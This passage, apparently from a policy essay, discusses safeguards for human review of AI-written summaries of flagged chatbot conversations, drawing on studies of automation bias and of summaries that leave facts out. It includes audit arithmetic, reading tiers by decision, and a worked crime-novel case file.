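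Showing the quoted message beside the claim, instead of behind a link, probably helps. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people often left linked sources unopened but engaged more with evidence shown in place. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a design in which clicking on a sentence opens the original note at the matching line. The 46 clinicians who tried it gave it 86 out of 100 for usability. The study didn't measure whether the clinicians caught more errors, and one of its authors works for a medical summarisation company.

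That tool matched each summary sentence to the line closest in meaning, and marked the sentence as verified if the similarity was high enough. It might well verify "The user owns a rifle" against the line "My brother owns a rifle." No system of links can reveal a retraction that the summary omits, because there is no sentence to click on.

### Fixed fields and a machine-made mark

Fixed fields make some omissions easier to notice. The summariser has to fill in who wrote each worrying message, when, whether it was part of a story, and what evidence counts against the concern. If it finds no retraction, it has to enter "none found" instead of leaving the subject out.

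Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) offer indirect support for this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They removed single facts from notes of medical consultations and asked model graders to find the faults. The graders were good at spotting added or altered facts, but when a fact was missing, they did little better than chance at scoring the faulty note below the complete one. Rewording the request didn't help much. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The better of two versions of this method flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones. That is useful but far from reliable, so a person still needs to check any form a model fills in.

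A form can also miss a problem that its designers didn't expect. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes. In one consultation, a clinician explicitly took back a treatment, but notes from two of the products recorded it as given. This error didn't fit any category in the published lists, so a form based on those lists would have had no field for it. Safety forms need a space for anything else that matters, and every field needs to allow the answer "unclear", or the model will tend to guess.

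Visibly marking text as machine-made takes even less effort. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), a second radiologist reviewed mammogram annotations made by either a colleague or an AI system. The second radiologists corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the annotations, and in 13.6% when they didn't. In safety review, the mark should stay attached when someone copies a sentence into a police referral. Otherwise, an officer may think an employee wrote the sentence after reading the chat.

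Distrusting a summary may not be enough to stop it from influencing a safety reviewer. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries of product reviews along with some of the reviews. Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 16% of cases, but it changed their opinion more than the reviews did in about 28%.

### What the reviewer reads, and in what order

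The same experiment supports having reviewers record a first judgment before they see the summary. By its estimates, a negative summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale when they saw it before the reviews, and by about 0.6 points when they saw it afterwards. Real reviews had about the same influence in either position. Most safety summaries are negative, so the order could matter a great deal in safety review, although judging whether a user is dangerous is very different from judging a product.

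Reviewers should be able to record "unclear" as their first judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists designs that researchers have tested, including an independent first reading and a record of each time the pathologist overrules the software.

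Not all the evidence favours this order. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, found no significant difference between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, who scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who saw it afterwards, who scored 82%. Both groups beat clinicians without AI, who scored 75%. Showing generally helpful advice first may do little harm, so this safeguard probably matters most when the summary is wrong. The safeguard also takes time, and a hurried reviewer can defeat it by always entering "unclear".

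Before a ban or referral, the reviewer should read the transcript, including the chatbot's replies, and not just sign the summary. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 clinic visits in Kenya in 2024. The software made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final record, even though clinicians could have changed it. A company can keep the ban button locked until the reviewer opens the transcript, but a record that it was opened doesn't prove that the reviewer read it.

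This rule can't cover every kind of ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Reading one conversation from each, at 12 minutes per conversation, would have taken about 2.3 million hours, or the full-time work of some 2,500 people over those six months. Many of those bans may have had nothing to do with what the user wrote. Requiring a full reading is more realistic when the company bans someone as a danger to others.

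Serious cases also need a second reader, who should form a view before learning the first reader's conclusion. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the first reader missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in 20 of them. In 13 other readings, the second reader dismissed a cancer that the first had found. The company therefore needs a third person to settle disagreements.

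A second reader is little help if both readers make the same mistake. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes this point about eye screening, where arbitration can correct an AI error only if the human readers don't share it. Two reviewers who rely on the same summary are likely to share its omissions. Experience may help. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers gave brain scans the lowest rating for suspicion 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% of the time when software had wrongly marked an aneurysm. The most experienced readers gave that rating just as often with the false marks as without AI. For police referrals, a second full reading would double the reading time, which is estimated at 400 hours a quarter.

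### Auditing dismissed cases

None of these checks will catch a threat the summary omits if the reviewer dismisses the case. The company has to have auditors read the full transcripts of a random sample of dismissed cases. As in the acceptance tests, the auditors should answer a fixed list of questions before they see the summary.

Medical evidence suggests that auditors would find many omissions. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software proposed ten possible omissions for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. Two doctors independently confirmed at least one important omission in 24 of the summaries. At least one doctor confirmed 141 of the 250 proposals, but both confirmed only 71. Without an agreed list of decisive facts, two auditors may disagree just as often.

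A small random audit can easily miss rare but serious errors. Suppose reviewers dismissed 5,000 cases, five of which contained real threats. The chance that an audit of 300 would include at least one of the five is about

1 − (1 − 300/5,000)⁵ = 27%

An audit can find more errors by also sampling cases on which two models disagree. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims about heart disease that an automated verifier had accepted. They found errors in 27% of the claims that a second model disputed, but in only 2% of those chosen at random. After adjusting for the extra disputed claims in the sample, the researchers estimated an overall error rate of 3.2%. A safety audit still needs randomly chosen cases, because two models can miss the same threat.

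An audit of 300 cases would take 60 hours at 12 minutes each. It would also expose the private conversations of mostly innocent people, so the company should remove names where it can and give the auditors access only for a short time.

### Provenance and earlier versions

To explain a wrong summary later, the company needs to keep the summary and a record of how it was made, including the full instructions and the model's version and settings. If someone edits the summary, the system should save the edit as a new version, with the editor's name, and leave the old one unchanged. A digital fingerprint of each version, kept separately, would reveal later tampering.

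The instructions given to the model are especially important to record. In their audit of AI scribes, Fox and colleagues had a model review 1,295 suspected errors twice, with the same evidence and settings. It confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. A safety file that stored only the model's name would not show that the instructions had changed. The researchers also couldn't get version numbers for any of the three scribes, so they could record when each product wrote a note but not which version wrote it.

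The case file needs the output as well as the instructions, because a model can write a different summary the next time, and the company may have retired the model by then. Laws on police reports differ over whether agencies must keep first drafts. Storage is cheap, but old versions can preserve sensitive material that a user has deleted, which is a reason to limit access strictly and set a fixed retention period. They may also help someone sue the company, but that is a poor reason to delete them, since they could equally show that a reviewer acted sensibly on what the file contained at the time.

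### When full reading costs too much

Reading everything invades users' privacy, distresses reviewers and can delay an urgent warning. A company can limit all three by matching the amount of reading to the decision:

| Decision | What a person reads first |
|---|---|
| Dismiss a case with nothing worrying in its fields | The flagged and quoted messages |
| Dismiss a case with a worrying field | Ten messages either side of each quoted one, and the user's latest messages |
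| Suspend an account briefly | The same, with a full reading within a day |
| Ban a user as dangerous | The whole conversation and anything the user wrote in the next 48 hours |
| Refer a user to the police | The same, plus related chats, with a second reader |
| Refer a user in an emergency | The quoted messages, those around them and the latest ones, with a second reader if one is available at once |

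In an emergency, the referral should state which parts nobody has read yet. The reviewer should then finish reading and send the police any correction the same day.

The window of ten messages and the limit of 48 hours are starting points. A company could test them by reading a sample of cases in full and counting how often that changes the decision. A window can also miss relevant messages. In the case of the man and his former manager, the retraction came the next morning, perhaps in a new chat, which is why the rules include the latest messages.

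OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and has them work within secure systems. Its software could also hide names and health details until a reviewer records a reason to see them. To protect reviewers, the software could blur images by default, and managers could avoid giving the same person several distressing cases in a row. These measures don't fully answer the objections, because somebody still has to read the worst conversations in full.

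### The crime novel chat, filed twice

Suppose a fight scene in message 22 of the crime novel chat triggers a flag. The bare file looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Crime novel plot help |
| Label and score | Violence, 0.58 |
| Summary | The user worked on a novel about a burglary. |
| Decision | Dismiss |

Everything in it is accurate, and most reviewers would make the same decision. With the safeguards, the file contains much more:

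| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| First judgment, before the summary | Reviewer A, after reading messages 12–32: "A fight in a novel. Probably dismiss." |
| Title (machine-made) | "Crime novel plot help", written from message 1 and never renamed |
| Label and score (machine-made) | Violence, 0.58, for message 22 alone; threshold 0.50 |
| Claim 1 (machine-made) | The user is plotting a novel. Message 1: "Help me plot a crime novel." |
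| Claim 2 (machine-made) | The user gave an address and wrote that a former girlfriend lives there. Message 37: "My ex really does live at [address]." |
| Speaker and date | The user wrote both messages, on 9 and 12 November 2026 |
| Fictional frame | Clear in messages 1–36; unclear in message 37, which asks how the burglar would get in without waking her |
| Evidence against the concern | 36 messages of plot and characters; in message 39 the user agrees to invent a house instead |
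| Threat, weapon or planned date outside the story | None found in messages 1–40 |
| What people have read | Reviewers A and B each read all 40 messages, including the replies |
| Second reader | Reviewer B, before seeing A's view: "Could be research, but she is a real person. Escalate." |
| Provenance | Summariser version 7, instructions version 12, 13 November, 9:40 am; settings, transcript fingerprint and first version stored |
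| Decision | Escalate and read the user's other recent chats; no ban or referral yet |

Reviewer A's first judgment was wrong because the flag pointed to the fight scene, and a window of ten messages around it ended at message 32. The summary corrected the mistake by quoting message 37. If the summariser had left that message out, A would probably have dismissed the case, and only an audit could have found the error.

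If the user's other chats contain 200 pages of the novel and nothing more about the former girlfriend, the senior reviewer can close the case. If the user asks in one of those chats what time she gets home from work, the reviewer may have grounds to refer the case to the police, and the referral should include both messages in the user's own words, with the model's replies.
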